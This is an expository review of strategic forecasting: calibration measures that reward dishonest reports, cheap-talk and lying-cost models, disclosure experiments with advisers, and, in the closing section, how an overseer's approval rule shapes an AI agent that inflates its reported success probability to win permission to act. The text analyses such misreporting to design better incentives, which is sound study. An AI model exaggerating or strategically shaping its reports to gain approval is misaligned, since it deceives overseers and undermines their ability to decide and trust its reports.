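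The difference between one run and ten matters because extremizing amplifies the noise in a forecast. If separate runs vary around their average with variance σ², averaging ten of them lowers the expected Brier score by 0.9σ². Averaging lowered the score by 0.0100 for Yuan and colleagues and by 0.0042 for Alur and colleagues, which implies that single runs typically differed from their average by about 0.11 and 0.07 respectively. Yuan and colleagues therefore extremized noisier forecasts, without averaging them first. In the same tests, pulling each single-run forecast towards the average for a group of related questions improved the score slightly, by 0.9%. That fits single runs being too spread out, although a version of this shrinkage in log odds made the score 2.3% worse.

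Less hedging by GPT-5.1 may also contribute, as suggested earlier. The prompt is an unlikely cause because it included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should encourage hedging and make extremizing more useful. Applying √3 to the ten-run average would help separate noise from a change in hedging, but Yuan and colleagues do not include this baseline.

GPT-5.1 may still have needed some correction, but its worse score shows that √3 was further from the right strength than no correction was. If the loss rises about equally on both sides of the best multiplier, that multiplier was below about 1.37. The right strength depends on the model, the number of runs and the set of questions, so a developer who changes any of these needs to check it again.

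### When the reward is low calibration error

A decision maker could judge the forecaster on its record of calibration instead of correcting its reports. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It groups events that received the same report, takes the gap between that report and the share of those events that happened, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An honest forecaster with accurate beliefs is calibrated in the long run, so it seems this measure should reward honesty.

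*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example where testing a forecaster on its past record rewards dishonest reports. The test groups events that received the same report and measures the gap between that report and the fraction of those events that happened. Each event has its own probability, drawn at random from between 1/3 and 2/3, and the forecaster knows all of them. If it reports honestly, no two reports are the same, so each group contains a single event. The fraction is then either 0 or 1, which makes every gap at least 1/3 and the average gap about 0.48. If the forecaster instead reports 0.5 every time, all the events fall into one group, and with 100 events the expected gap is about 0.04. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly favors the honest reports, at 0.241 compared with 0.250 for the constant one.

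Coarser reports reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose 50 events have a probability of 0.4 and 50 have a probability of 0.6. Honest reports form two groups of 50, and chance alone produces an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.055 on average. A constant report of 0.5 puts all 100 events in one group, where more of the chance variation averages out, so the average ECE falls to about 0.039. Hartline and colleagues prove that for the calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. A forecaster judged by these measures therefore has a reason to report one average probability instead of its actual beliefs about each event.

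Their alternative is the *averaged two-bin calibration error*, or ATB. It splits the reports at a boundary q and computes

[(sum of r − y over reports below q)² + (sum of r − y over the other reports)²] / T²,

where T is the number of events. ATB is the average of this quantity when q is uniform between 0 and 1.

Unlike standard binned measures, ATB does not divide each group's error by the size of the group. To see why that helps, return to the 100 events with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Each outcome has a variance of 0.24. Under honest reporting, the expected squared error from chance is 50 × 0.24 for each group, or 24 in total. If all the events are in one group, it is 100 × 0.24, which is also 24. Because variances of independent outcomes add up, the forecaster can't reduce the noise by regrouping events. In general the expected ATB equals

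(ATB with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes) + (sum of p(1 − p)) / T².

The first term is never negative and is zero for honest reports, and the second does not depend on the reports, so honest reporting is always optimal. Hartline and colleagues also show that dividing the sorted reports into equally sized groups makes the ordinary squared version of binned ECE truthful, because the forecaster then cannot control the group sizes.

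ATB gives only a weak incentive to be informative. In the example with 100 events between 1/3 and 2/3, honest reports have an expected ATB of 0.00241 and the constant report 0.00250, each exactly a hundredth of the corresponding Brier score. Honesty is the single best strategy if the events are a random sample, but its advantage is inversely proportional to the number of events. The advantage shrinks because a calibration measure should approach zero for any calibrated forecaster, informative or not.

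The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent and that the forecaster submits every report before seeing any result. Forecasting questions are often related, and in that case honest reports may not minimize the expected ATB. Take two questions that always resolve the same way, each with a probability of 0.5. Honest reports have an ATB of 0.25. Reporting 0.21 on one and 0.79 on the other lowers the expected ATB to about 0.20. Many boundaries fall between these two reports, and for those boundaries ATB squares the two errors separately instead of adding them first.

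### Cancelling past errors

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can use later reports to repair its record. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, describe a sequence of three-event blocks: a fair coin toss, an event that certainly won't happen, and one that certainly will. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about four, and that difference counts as calibration error.

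A strategic forecaster also starts each block with 0.5. It then reports 0.5 for the second event, even though it knows that event won't happen if the coin landed heads and will happen if it landed tails. Exactly one of the two events in each block happens, and both reports are 0.5, so the record is perfectly calibrated. But the expected Brier penalty per block doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

A strategic forecaster can score better than an honest one even on ordinary sequences of events. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events with probabilities not too close to 0 or 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error, a common measure, grows at least in proportion to √T, where T is the number of events. A strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly.

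Their remedy is to calculate the error on a random subset of the events, including each with probability one half, and to average over the possible subsets. The strategic forecaster can then no longer rely on an error and its repair being in the same subset. In the coin example, the two errors cancel if both events are in the subset, and neither matters if both are left out, but half the time only one of them counts. An honest forecaster's single coin error also counts half the time. The two strategies have the same distribution of errors, so the strategic forecaster gains nothing by making errors cancel.

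For general sequences, Haghtalab and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Under their subsampled measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve. This rules out the enormous advantages that strategic forecasters have under older measures, though a smaller advantage may remain.

### Hedging to protect decision makers

Forecasters can gain from misreporting in a third way when the measure is based on the decisions people make with the forecasts. *U-calibration* compares how well a decision maker did by following the forecasts with how well they would have done by acting throughout on the best single probability, chosen with hindsight. The score is the largest shortfall among all decision makers whose gains and losses lie within fixed bounds. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025)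 shows that U-calibration rewards a forecaster for exaggerating its uncertainty.

In their example, half the events have a probability of 0.2 and half have a probability of 0.8. Suppose there are 100 of each, and by chance 24 of the first group happen. A decision maker acts when the forecast exceeds 0.22, losing 0.22 each time they act unnecessarily and 0.78 each time they fail to act when the event happens. If they are told 0.2 for the first group, they don't act, and they lose 24 × 0.78 = 18.7. If they had acted every time, they would have lost 76 × 0.22 = 16.7. Honest forecasts therefore left them slightly worse off than a constant forecast above 0.22 would have, and U-calibration counts the difference.

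If the forecaster reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the same decision maker acts every time and has no such regret. Someone with a threshold just above 0.4 still wouldn't act on a report of 0.4, but would regret this only if more than 40 of the 100 events happened, which is five standard deviations above the expected 20. Hedging thus almost eliminates the measured error, but it makes the forecasts worse. A decision maker with a threshold of 0.3 now acts on events with a probability of 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.24 each, when the expected loss from not acting would have been 0.14. U-calibration doesn't count this difference because it compares the hedged forecasts with a constant forecast rather than with honest ones.

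Random subsampling doesn't help here, because the hedge leaves a wide margin in almost any large subset. Qiao and Zhao therefore propose *step calibration*. For each threshold, it sums outcomes minus reports over all reports at or below that threshold, and the error is the largest absolute sum. This measure penalizes excessive caution. In the example, hedging gives an error of about 20, since reports of 0.4 on 100 events imply 40 successes and only about 20 occur. An honest forecaster's error is typically about 5.

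When events are independent, honest reporting under step calibration with random subsampling has an error within a constant factor of the best strategy's. For dependent events, Qiao and Zhao prove that no measure can protect every decision maker, give accurate forecasters a low error and always be close to truthful. The sequences that rule this out need probabilities that depend on earlier outcomes and are set with unlimited precision. If each probability includes some random noise, honest reporting under subsampled step calibration is again within some factor of the best strategy, and that factor grows slowly as the noise gets smaller.

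### Passing a calibration test while influencing decisions

A forecaster may care about what the decision maker does. For example, suppose an investment adviser knows that an asset has a 0.2 chance of rising on half of all days and a 0.8 chance on the other half. A client buys whenever the adviser's forecast is at least 0.6, and the adviser earns a commission on each purchase. The client checks the adviser's calibration and stops listening if it is poor.

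Honest forecasts lead to a purchase on 50% of days. But the adviser can report 0.6 on all the 0.8 days and on half of the 0.2 days, and report 0.2 on the rest. The asset then rises on

(0.50 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2) / 0.75 = 60%

of the days with a forecast of 0.6. The reports are perfectly calibrated, and the client buys on 75% of days.

The adviser's reports are a *mean-preserving contraction* of the honest forecasts, meaning that each report equals the average of the honest probabilities behind it. Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes with stable long-run behaviour, calibration allows these distributions of forecasts and no others. If a report of 0.6 is calibrated, the event must happen on 60% of the days with that report in the long run. That frequency equals the average of the true probabilities on those days, so the average must be 0.6. Conversely, an adviser can merge honest forecasts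 in any way and pass the test in the long run, as long as each report equals the average of the forecasts it replaces.

Calibration therefore limits exaggeration but allows vagueness. The adviser can't regularly report 0.9, because no mix of days with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 averages 0.9. Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial platform that values both precise forecasts and the time users spend looking for more information. In their example, the true probability is either 0.05 or 0.95. With suitable weights on the two aims, the calibrated forecasts that serve the platform best are 0.15 and 0.85. It produces them by swapping the two forecasts on one day in nine.

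If the penalty for failing the calibration test is high enough, an informed forecaster can earn at most what it would earn in Bayesian persuasion, a standard economic model in which the sender of information commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The test replaces that commitment because it makes the client willing to take each forecast at face value. The adviser's maximum is the 75% already found.

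This leaves the client worse off. Suppose a mistaken purchase costs 0.6 and a missed rise costs 0.4, which makes 0.6 the right threshold. The client's expected loss would be 0.10 a day with honest forecasts, but it is 0.20 with the adviser's, the same as if the client ignored the adviser and never bought. Jain and Perchet show that anyone who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as with any single fixed action, and here the client does no better than that minimum.

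Recalibration can't help the client either. An analyst who fits a map to the adviser's record finds that events given probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 happen 20% and 60% of the time, so the analyst leaves the reports unchanged.

### Allowing or charging for miscalibration

Real tests have to tolerate some error, and a forecaster with a stake can exploit that tolerance. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) look for a forecaster's best strategy when its expected calibration error (ECE) must stay within a limit. With a limit of 0.02, the adviser can report 0.6 on 80% of days. The asset rises on 57.5% of those days, so the gap is 0.025, and multiplying it by the 80% share of days gives exactly 0.02. Each additional percentage point of allowed error produces purchases on another 2.5% of days.

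Feng and Tang prove that when the forecaster's payoff depends only on how the decision maker responds, the best strategy makes high reports too high, low reports too low, and those in between exactly calibrated, though some of these ranges may be empty. The adviser overstates its highest report and has nothing to gain from distorting its lowest. A stricter budget isn't always better for the decision maker. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, a looser budget leads the forecaster to a strategy that leaves both better off.

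Another approach is to charge for miscalibration. In Guo and Shmaya's *Costly Miscalibration* (2021), as Jain and Perchet describe it, the forecaster pays in proportion to the expected distance between its forecasts and the true probabilities given those forecasts. Suppose the adviser pays k commissions per unit of this distance, and the client still takes forecasts at face value. Once the reports of 0.6 are exactly calibrated, reporting 0.6 on one more day when the true probability is 0.2 earns one commission and costs 0.4k commissions.

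- If k is below 2.5, the adviser reports 0.6 every day, although the asset rises on only half of them.
- If k is above 2.5, it stops at 75% of days, where its reports are calibrated.

Raising k further changes nothing, because an adviser who merges days in the right proportions stays calibrated and incurs no penalty. A Brier penalty could deter this merging because it applies to each report separately. Reporting 0.6 on a 0.2 day adds 0.16 to the expected penalty whatever the adviser reports on other days, so the adviser would have no incentive to do it if each unit of penalty cost more than 6.25 commissions.

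The client in this calculation takes a report of 0.6 at face value. In the game Guo and Shmaya study, the decision maker instead responds to the forecaster's strategy, and Feng and Tang note that the equilibrium depends crucially on the size of the miscalibration cost. When k is below 2.5, a client who understands the adviser's incentives knows that a report of 0.6 means a probability of 0.5 and doesn't buy, so the adviser has to report a higher number to make a sale.

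## What happens when a forecaster with a stake in the decision expects to be discounted?

When a client discounts an adviser's forecasts because the adviser earns a commission, the adviser has a reason to raise them further. How much the adviser loses by exaggerating mostly determines whether this stops escalating and how much the client can still learn from the forecasts.

### When words are free

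Economists call communication *cheap talk* when a sender can say anything without direct penalty and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic model in 1982, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) summarises and extends it. In the model's standard example, a forecaster's belief p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A decision maker chooses a number, such as the share of a fund to invest, and wants it to equal p. The forecaster wants it to equal p + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Each loses the square of the gap between the number chosen and the number they want.

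Let b = 0.05. If the decision maker takes reports at face value, the forecaster adds 0.05 to its belief. If the decision maker subtracts 0.05, the forecaster adds 0.10, and so on, so no exact report is credible. A vague one can be. The most informative equilibrium has three messages:

| Forecaster's belief | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A forecaster who believes 0.40 would like a decision of 0.45. The only possible decisions are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73, and 0.30 is the closest, so the forecaster names the correct range. For forecasters with beliefs near a boundary to do the same, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it, where b is the gap between the decision a forecaster wants and what they believe. Here b is 0.05, so each range is 0.20 wider than the last. A larger b allows fewer ranges, and once it reaches 0.25 the forecaster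 can convey nothing.

This is pooling. For example, beliefs of 0.50 and 0.95 lead to the same message. The decision maker's average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without any forecast. The imprecision also hurts the forecaster, so both would be better off if the forecaster could commit to honesty. Kartik cites a result by Wouter Dessein that, in this example, the decision maker does better to let the forecaster decide whenever cheap talk could convey any information. With b = 0.05, letting the forecaster decide gives an average squared error of only 0.05², or 0.0025.

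### When exaggeration has a cost

Forecasters usually have some reason not to exaggerate. Kartik mentions audits, the effort of falsifying accounts, and people's dislike of lying. Laboratory participants often reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts, which he considers consistent with such deterrents. Applying a Brier score to the raw report also discourages exaggeration.

Suppose the decision maker subtracts a constant c from every report, and lying costs the forecaster k(r − p)². The forecaster then minimises

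(r − c − p − b)² + k(r − p)²,

and its best exaggeration is

r − p = (c + b)/(1 + k).

If the decision maker subtracts another 0.01, the forecaster adds only 0.01/(1 + k). With k = 0.25, that is 0.008. Suppose that after each round the decision maker measures the average exaggeration from outcomes and subtracts it in the next round. (One who could commit to a correction in advance might choose differently.) With b = 0.05, the rounds go as follows:

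| Round | Decision maker subtracts | Forecaster adds | Error left in the corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.179 | 0.005 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

The process settles when the forecaster adds exactly what the decision maker subtracts, which happens at c = b/k. The reports are then much too high, but the corrected forecasts are unbiased. If k = 0, the process never settles, and the exaggeration grows by 0.05 every round.

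At the limit the forecaster gains nothing from exaggerating, since the decision is p, but each forecast still incurs a lying penalty of 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.01. The forecaster can't stop exaggerating on its own, because the decision maker would correct an honest 0.50 to 0.30. The penalty incurred is b²/k, so halving the penalty coefficient k doubles it.

*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) proves a general version of this result for scales with no upper limit, such as a share price. However small the penalty for lying, there is an equilibrium in which each belief leads to a different inflated report, so a reader who understands the inflation can recover the belief. If the scale has a lowest value, inflation is zero there and rises towards b/k as the belief increases.

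The exaggeration can settle only if the penalty depends on the raw report. If the penalty is k times the squared error of the *corrected* forecast, the forecaster's loss is (r − c − p − b)² + k(r − c − p)², and it adds c + b/(1 + k). In the example, that is always 0.04 more than the decision maker subtracts, so the exaggeration never settles. The penalty only reduces the conflict of interest from 0.05 to 0.04. The result is still cheap talk, though the forecaster can now credibly distinguish up to four ranges instead of three. Eilat and Neeman (2023) study penalties of this kind, which depend on how far the reader is misled, and show that they span the range from cheap talk to full commitment.

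*Costly miscalibration* studies a forecaster who is penalized for miscalibrated forecasts. In the equilibrium that is best for the forecaster, the forecasts are calibrated. When the penalty is low, the forecasts are further apart and the customer responds less to them, which limits what the forecaster could gain by exaggerating.

### When the scale runs out

Probabilities stop at 1, and a forecaster who believes 0.9 can't add 0.2. Kartik proves that on a bounded scale no lying cost, however high, lets every belief have its own report. In the equilibrium he considers most plausible, low beliefs get separate reports and high ones pool at the top. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.25, his equations give:

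| Belief | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The decision maker recovers any belief below 0.80 exactly but can't distinguish 0.82 from 0.99. Even so, the average squared error is only 0.0007, compared with 0.016 under cheap talk and 0.0025 when the forecaster decides. Raising k to 1 moves the start of the pool from 0.80 to 0.93. As k approaches zero, the pool spreads down the whole scale and everyone claims certainty. Forecasters can then convey information only through differences in wording that carry no penalty, which again limits them to the coarse ranges of cheap talk.

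Stock recommendations in the 1990s roughly fit this pattern. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites figures showing that "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and 50 to 1 by its end. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated it "buy" or "strong buy".

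### Readers who take reports literally

An inflated report does no harm to a reader who decodes it. Kartik and colleagues also consider an audience in which some readers believe whatever they read, and a forecaster who wants the audience's average response to be b above the truth. If a share α of readers is naive, the forecaster adds b/α to its report. With b = 0.05 and a quarter of readers naive, it adds 0.20. The naive readers are then 0.20 too high, the others work out the truth, and the average response is 0.05 too high.

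Warning some of the naive readers makes things worse for the rest. If only a tenth of the audience remains naive, the forecaster adds 0.50, provided the scale has room. The total squared error across the audience, b²/α, rises from 0.010 to 0.025 even though fewer people are misled. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible reason for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment banking. Such rules protect naive investors and don't affect those who can already decode the recommendations.

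A forecaster with only one reader, who may be naive, has a reason to limit its exaggeration, because a naive reader would respond to a large exaggeration by overshooting the decision the forecaster wants. Kartik shows that a probability q of naivety acts like a penalty for lying with k = q/(1 − q), except that the penalty is smallest when the report is p + b, not p. A one-in-five chance of naivety gives k = 0.25.

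Readers can be partly naive even after a warning. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion's source wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggestions pulled answers strongly in their direction, and the warnings had no significant effect.

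### Forecasters whose bias is unknown

The b/k result also holds only if the decision maker knows how biased the forecaster is. Suppose half of all forecasters have no stake and half have b = 0.10, and the decision maker can't tell which is which. If all beliefs are about equally common and k is still 0.25, the decision maker again ends up subtracting 0.20. A biased forecaster adds 0.24, while an unbiased one adds 0.16 only because it expects the discount.

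A report of 0.70 may then come from a belief of 0.54 or one of 0.46. The decision maker corrects it to 0.50, which is the average of the two beliefs but always differs from the forecaster's actual belief by 0.04. The decision maker could reverse the distortion if they knew which forecaster had made the report, as is also true when forecasters make different guesses about the correction.

Forecasters may also differ in how easily they exaggerate. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can raise their action above the natural one. Higher stakes make actions more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

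Suppose forecasters gain s for each unit by which they raise the decision and lose k(r − p)² by lying, as before. If the decision maker subtracts a constant, their best strategy is to exaggerate by s/(2k). With s = 0.05, forecasters with k = 0.25 add 0.10 and those with k = 0.50 add 0.05, so subtracting the average leaves an error of 0.025. Doubling the stakes doubles that error to 0.05. Frankel and Kartik point out that showing people's actions to additional observers can therefore worsen the information of those who were already watching. A forecaster's reports may become less useful to its first client when a second client starts receiving them.

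Discounting can lead a forecaster to exaggerate even when both sides want the same decision. In Valsecchi (2023), *Forecasts as Repeated Cheap Talk from an Expert of Unknown Statistical Bias*, an expert trusts its own probabilities, while the decision maker suspects that they contain a systematic error. If the decision maker gives a weight of 0.2 to the possibility that a forecast is pure noise, an honest report of 0.90 leaves them with a belief of 0.82. The expert wants that belief to be 0.90, so it exaggerates its report.

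The decision maker expects this, and as in cheap talk, the message reveals only which range the forecaster's belief falls in. Valsecchi proves that full revelation never occurs. Near 50%, the forecaster and decision maker hardly disagree, so the ranges there can be very narrow, and an equilibrium can have any number of them. But solving Valsecchi's conditions for a weight of 0.2 shows that even with infinitely many ranges, the forecaster sends the same message for every belief above about 0.69, and the decision maker then puts the probability at 0.78.

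If the expert will advise again and the decision maker learns the outcome of the first round, a bold forecast that fails damages the expert's reputation. An expert who cares only about reputation in the first round reports probabilities closer to 50% than it believes. One who also cares about the first decision has reasons to shift its report both toward 50% and away from it, and these partly offset each other. Valsecchi finds that the expert and the decision maker then both expect to do better in the first round than they would without a second.

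### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when advisers know their audience is aware of their conflict of interest. Cain's thesis gives the details. The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators, and asked the estimators to value six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, while advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

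Estimators earned more for accurate estimates in all three conditions. In one condition, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, and the estimators knew this. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 above the true value. Estimators learned of this conflict in only one of those two conditions, and advisers knew whether the estimators would learn of it.

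| Average | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's absolute error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the gap between advisers' advice and their private estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. Advice rose by $4.00 but estimators' estimates rose by only $1.33, so estimators offset about two thirds of the extra exaggeration. Neither the extra discounting nor the rise in estimators' estimates was statistically significant. Estimators' errors increased significantly, and the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

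The average estimate under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's general tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual estimates were less accurate than when the conflict was hidden. Measured against the average private estimate of advisers with no conflict, which allows for the general undervaluation, the error was also larger under disclosure, at $6.20 compared with $4.52.

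Advisers' exaggeration also varied more after disclosure. Its standard deviation rose from $4.10 to $6.35, so an estimator who knew the average exaggeration and subtracted it would still have made large errors, which is the unknown-bias problem again. Estimators did not learn to correct the advice either. When the researchers announced the true values in the last three rounds, estimators earned slightly less than before, though three rounds is a short time to learn.

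### Strategic exaggeration and moral licence

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may raise a number because they expect the audience to discount it (*strategic exaggeration*), or they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned (*moral licence*). Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, admit that the strategic explanation looks odd, since an adviser who profits from exaggeration should exaggerate as much as possible even without a discount. This puzzle disappears if advisers dislike lying. Such an adviser stops short of the maximum, and exaggerates more when the discount makes a given lie less effective.

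In the linear model, strategic exaggeration is a response to a higher expected discount, c, whereas moral licence lowers k. Starting from b = 0.05, k = 0.25 and no discount, expecting a discount of 0.04 raises the exaggeration from 0.040 to 0.072. Halving k instead raises it only to 0.044 at first, but doubles its eventual level, b/k, from 0.20 to 0.40. On a bounded scale, that higher level would pool many more beliefs at the top.

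The coin-jar experiment can't separate the two, because disclosure changed both at once, but Loewenstein and colleagues describe follow-up studies that tried to. In one, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they feared that estimators would disregard an obvious exaggeration. In another, participants judged misleading advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. This second result is good evidence that disclosure loosens people's standards, though the study measured their judgements and not how far they would inflate a number.

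### Later tests

Cain's thesis reports a second experiment, with 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. It addresses two objections to the first experiment, because estimators had detailed information about each house and people did not generally undervalue the houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when it was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it, compared with about $204,500 from advisers without one. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, which made their estimates more accurate than the advice. They still earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

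*Biased Advice* (Robertson 2010) repeated the coin task online, but only with estimators. Robertson gave them the average advice from the original experiment, so he tested whether people discount enough, not whether disclosure makes advisers exaggerate. The estimators' average error, measured against the private estimates of unconflicted advisers, was $4.85 when they received the hidden-conflict advice and $6.49 when they received the more inflated advice with the conflict disclosed. These results were close to the original ones.

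Robertson also asked some people to value the jars with no advice, and they were wrong by $11.65 on average. Even heavily biased advice was therefore better than none, and people who responded to the disclosure by ignoring the advice had only their own poor estimates to use. He calculates that laypeople's errors were more than four times the advisers', but he compares the advisers' average estimate with the average value of all six jars, which lets errors on different jars cancel. Jar by jar, the advisers' average estimate was off by $3.29, so the true ratio is at most about 3.5. This correction doesn't undermine his argument that disclosure is more likely to help where advisers know little more than their clients, as may be true of stock pickers, because those clients lose less by relying on their own judgment.

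Disclosure may also fail to produce any discount. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers earned a prize if another person chose the worse of two lotteries. Among people advised to choose the worse lottery, 52% did so when the conflict was hidden and 81% did so when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made them trust the advice less but feel more pressure to help the adviser. They were far less likely to comply when they learned of the conflict privately from someone else. An adviser who expected disclosure to increase compliance would have no discount to compensate for.

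Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. They cite a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic drugs. In another study they cite, state laws requiring public disclosure reduced drug companies' payments to doctors who had accepted less than $100 but increased payments to those who had accepted more.

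## What happens when the report decides whether the forecaster is trusted or overridden?

Decision makers often have only two options. An overseer either lets an AI agent run the code it has written or stops it, and a client either hires a contractor or does the job some other way. The report then determines whether the forecaster gets what it wants, and a small exaggeration near the threshold can change the decision. An accuracy score penalizes every exaggeration, but a forecaster with only a reputation to protect loses nothing unless someone detects the exaggeration.

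### Scoring a forecaster who cares about the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor planning a ceremony. She will rent a banquet hall if the forecast probability of rain is high enough, and otherwise hold the ceremony in the park. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains a little if the mayor rents it. The forecaster's total reward is therefore an accuracy score plus any benefit from the mayor's decision.

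Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the forecast chance of rain is 0.40 or more, and the rental is worth 0.09 to the forecaster in units of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.35 can report 0.40, which adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected penalty and gains 0.09. Reporting 0.40 benefits the forecaster for any belief between 0.10 and 0.40, because the added penalty is less than 0.3² = 0.09. The mayor therefore rents the hall even when the forecaster believes the chance of rain is just above 10%.

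Boutilier's remedy is to subtract from the score exactly what the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor deducts 0.09 whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster's total reward is just the accuracy score, so honesty is optimal. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision taken.

The mayor doesn't need to reveal her threshold as long as she promises to deduct the value of whatever she decides. Hiding the threshold while paying an ordinary score works less well. This weakens the incentive to misreport, but a forecaster with a good guess about the threshold will still exaggerate when its belief is just below it.

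The deduction can leave the forecaster owing money. In this example its expected Brier penalty can reach 0.25, and the deduction adds 0.09, so the mayor must also pay a fixed fee of 0.34 per forecast to ensure that an honest forecaster never expects to lose money. Boutilier suggests looking for experts who have little stake in the decision, or who want the same decision as the person asking, because they need less compensation.

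The mayor must also know what the rental is worth to the forecaster. If she deducts 0.09 and the true value is 0.10, a stake of 0.01 remains, and a forecaster whose belief is less than 0.1 below the threshold will still inflate its report. Boutilier proves general limits of this kind on how far a forecaster will misreport when the decision maker knows its interests only roughly. The resulting mistakes do little harm, because near the threshold the two venues are almost equally good for the mayor.

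### Why perfect decisions require pooling

Lovén and Tarkoma start from the same reward but rule out the deduction. When an AI agent asks for permission to act, training or an outside standard has already fixed its accuracy score, so the overseer can choose only the approval rule. Under the Brier score, an agent with belief p that reports r expects

v × (chance of approval after r) − (r − p)²,

where v is the value of approval in units of score and (r − p)² is the expected penalty that misreporting adds.

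Suppose first that v is again 0.09 and that the chance of approval equals the report, so a report of 0.60 wins approval 60% of the time. The best report is then p + 0.045 for every belief p up to 0.955. This is the same constant shift described earlier for bonuses that rise in a straight line, and an overseer who knows v can subtract the shift to recover p. Any other straight-line (*affine*) approval rule also adds a constant, equal to half of v times the slope. Under the logarithmic score, the shift varies with the belief, but the overseer can still recover p as r − 0.09r(1 − r), where r is the report.

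The reports are usable, but the overseer makes poor decisions with them. It approves 24.5% of the proposals that have a 0.2 chance of success and refuses 15.5% of those with a 0.8 chance. Subtracting 0.045 from each report and then approving everything above a threshold doesn't solve this, because the approval rule becomes a step function and the agent will change its reports in response.

Suppose an approved action gains the overseer 0.6 if it succeeds and loses 0.4 if it fails, while a refusal gains nothing. Approving a proposal with success probability p is then worth p − 0.4 on average, so the overseer wants to approve when the forecaster's belief is above 0.4 and refuse when it is below. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule that does this must cause pooling.

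1. No agent with a belief below 0.4 may find approval worth its price. A report of r above 0.4 can therefore win approval with a chance of at most (r − 0.4)²/0.09, and a report below 0.4 can't win it at all.
2. That limit reaches 100% only when r = 0.7.
3. An agent that believes 0.45 must be certain of approval, so it has to report at least 0.7. The cheapest such report is 0.7 itself, and the same is true for every belief between 0.4 and 0.7.

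The simplest rule of this kind approves every report of 0.70 or more and refuses the rest.

| Belief | Added penalty for reporting 0.70 | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2500 | 0.20 | Refuse |
| 0.39 | 0.0961 | 0.39 | Refuse |
| 0.41 | 0.0841 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.69 | 0.0001 | 0.70 | Approve |
| 0.85 | – | 0.85 | Approve |

An agent that believes 0.39 could win approval worth 0.09 by reporting 0.70, but the lie would lower its expected score by 0.0961, so it reports honestly. An agent that believes 0.41 would gain more from approval than it would lose by lying. Agents with beliefs above 0.70 already meet the approval threshold and have no reason to change their reports. The overseer makes the same decisions it would make if it could see every belief.

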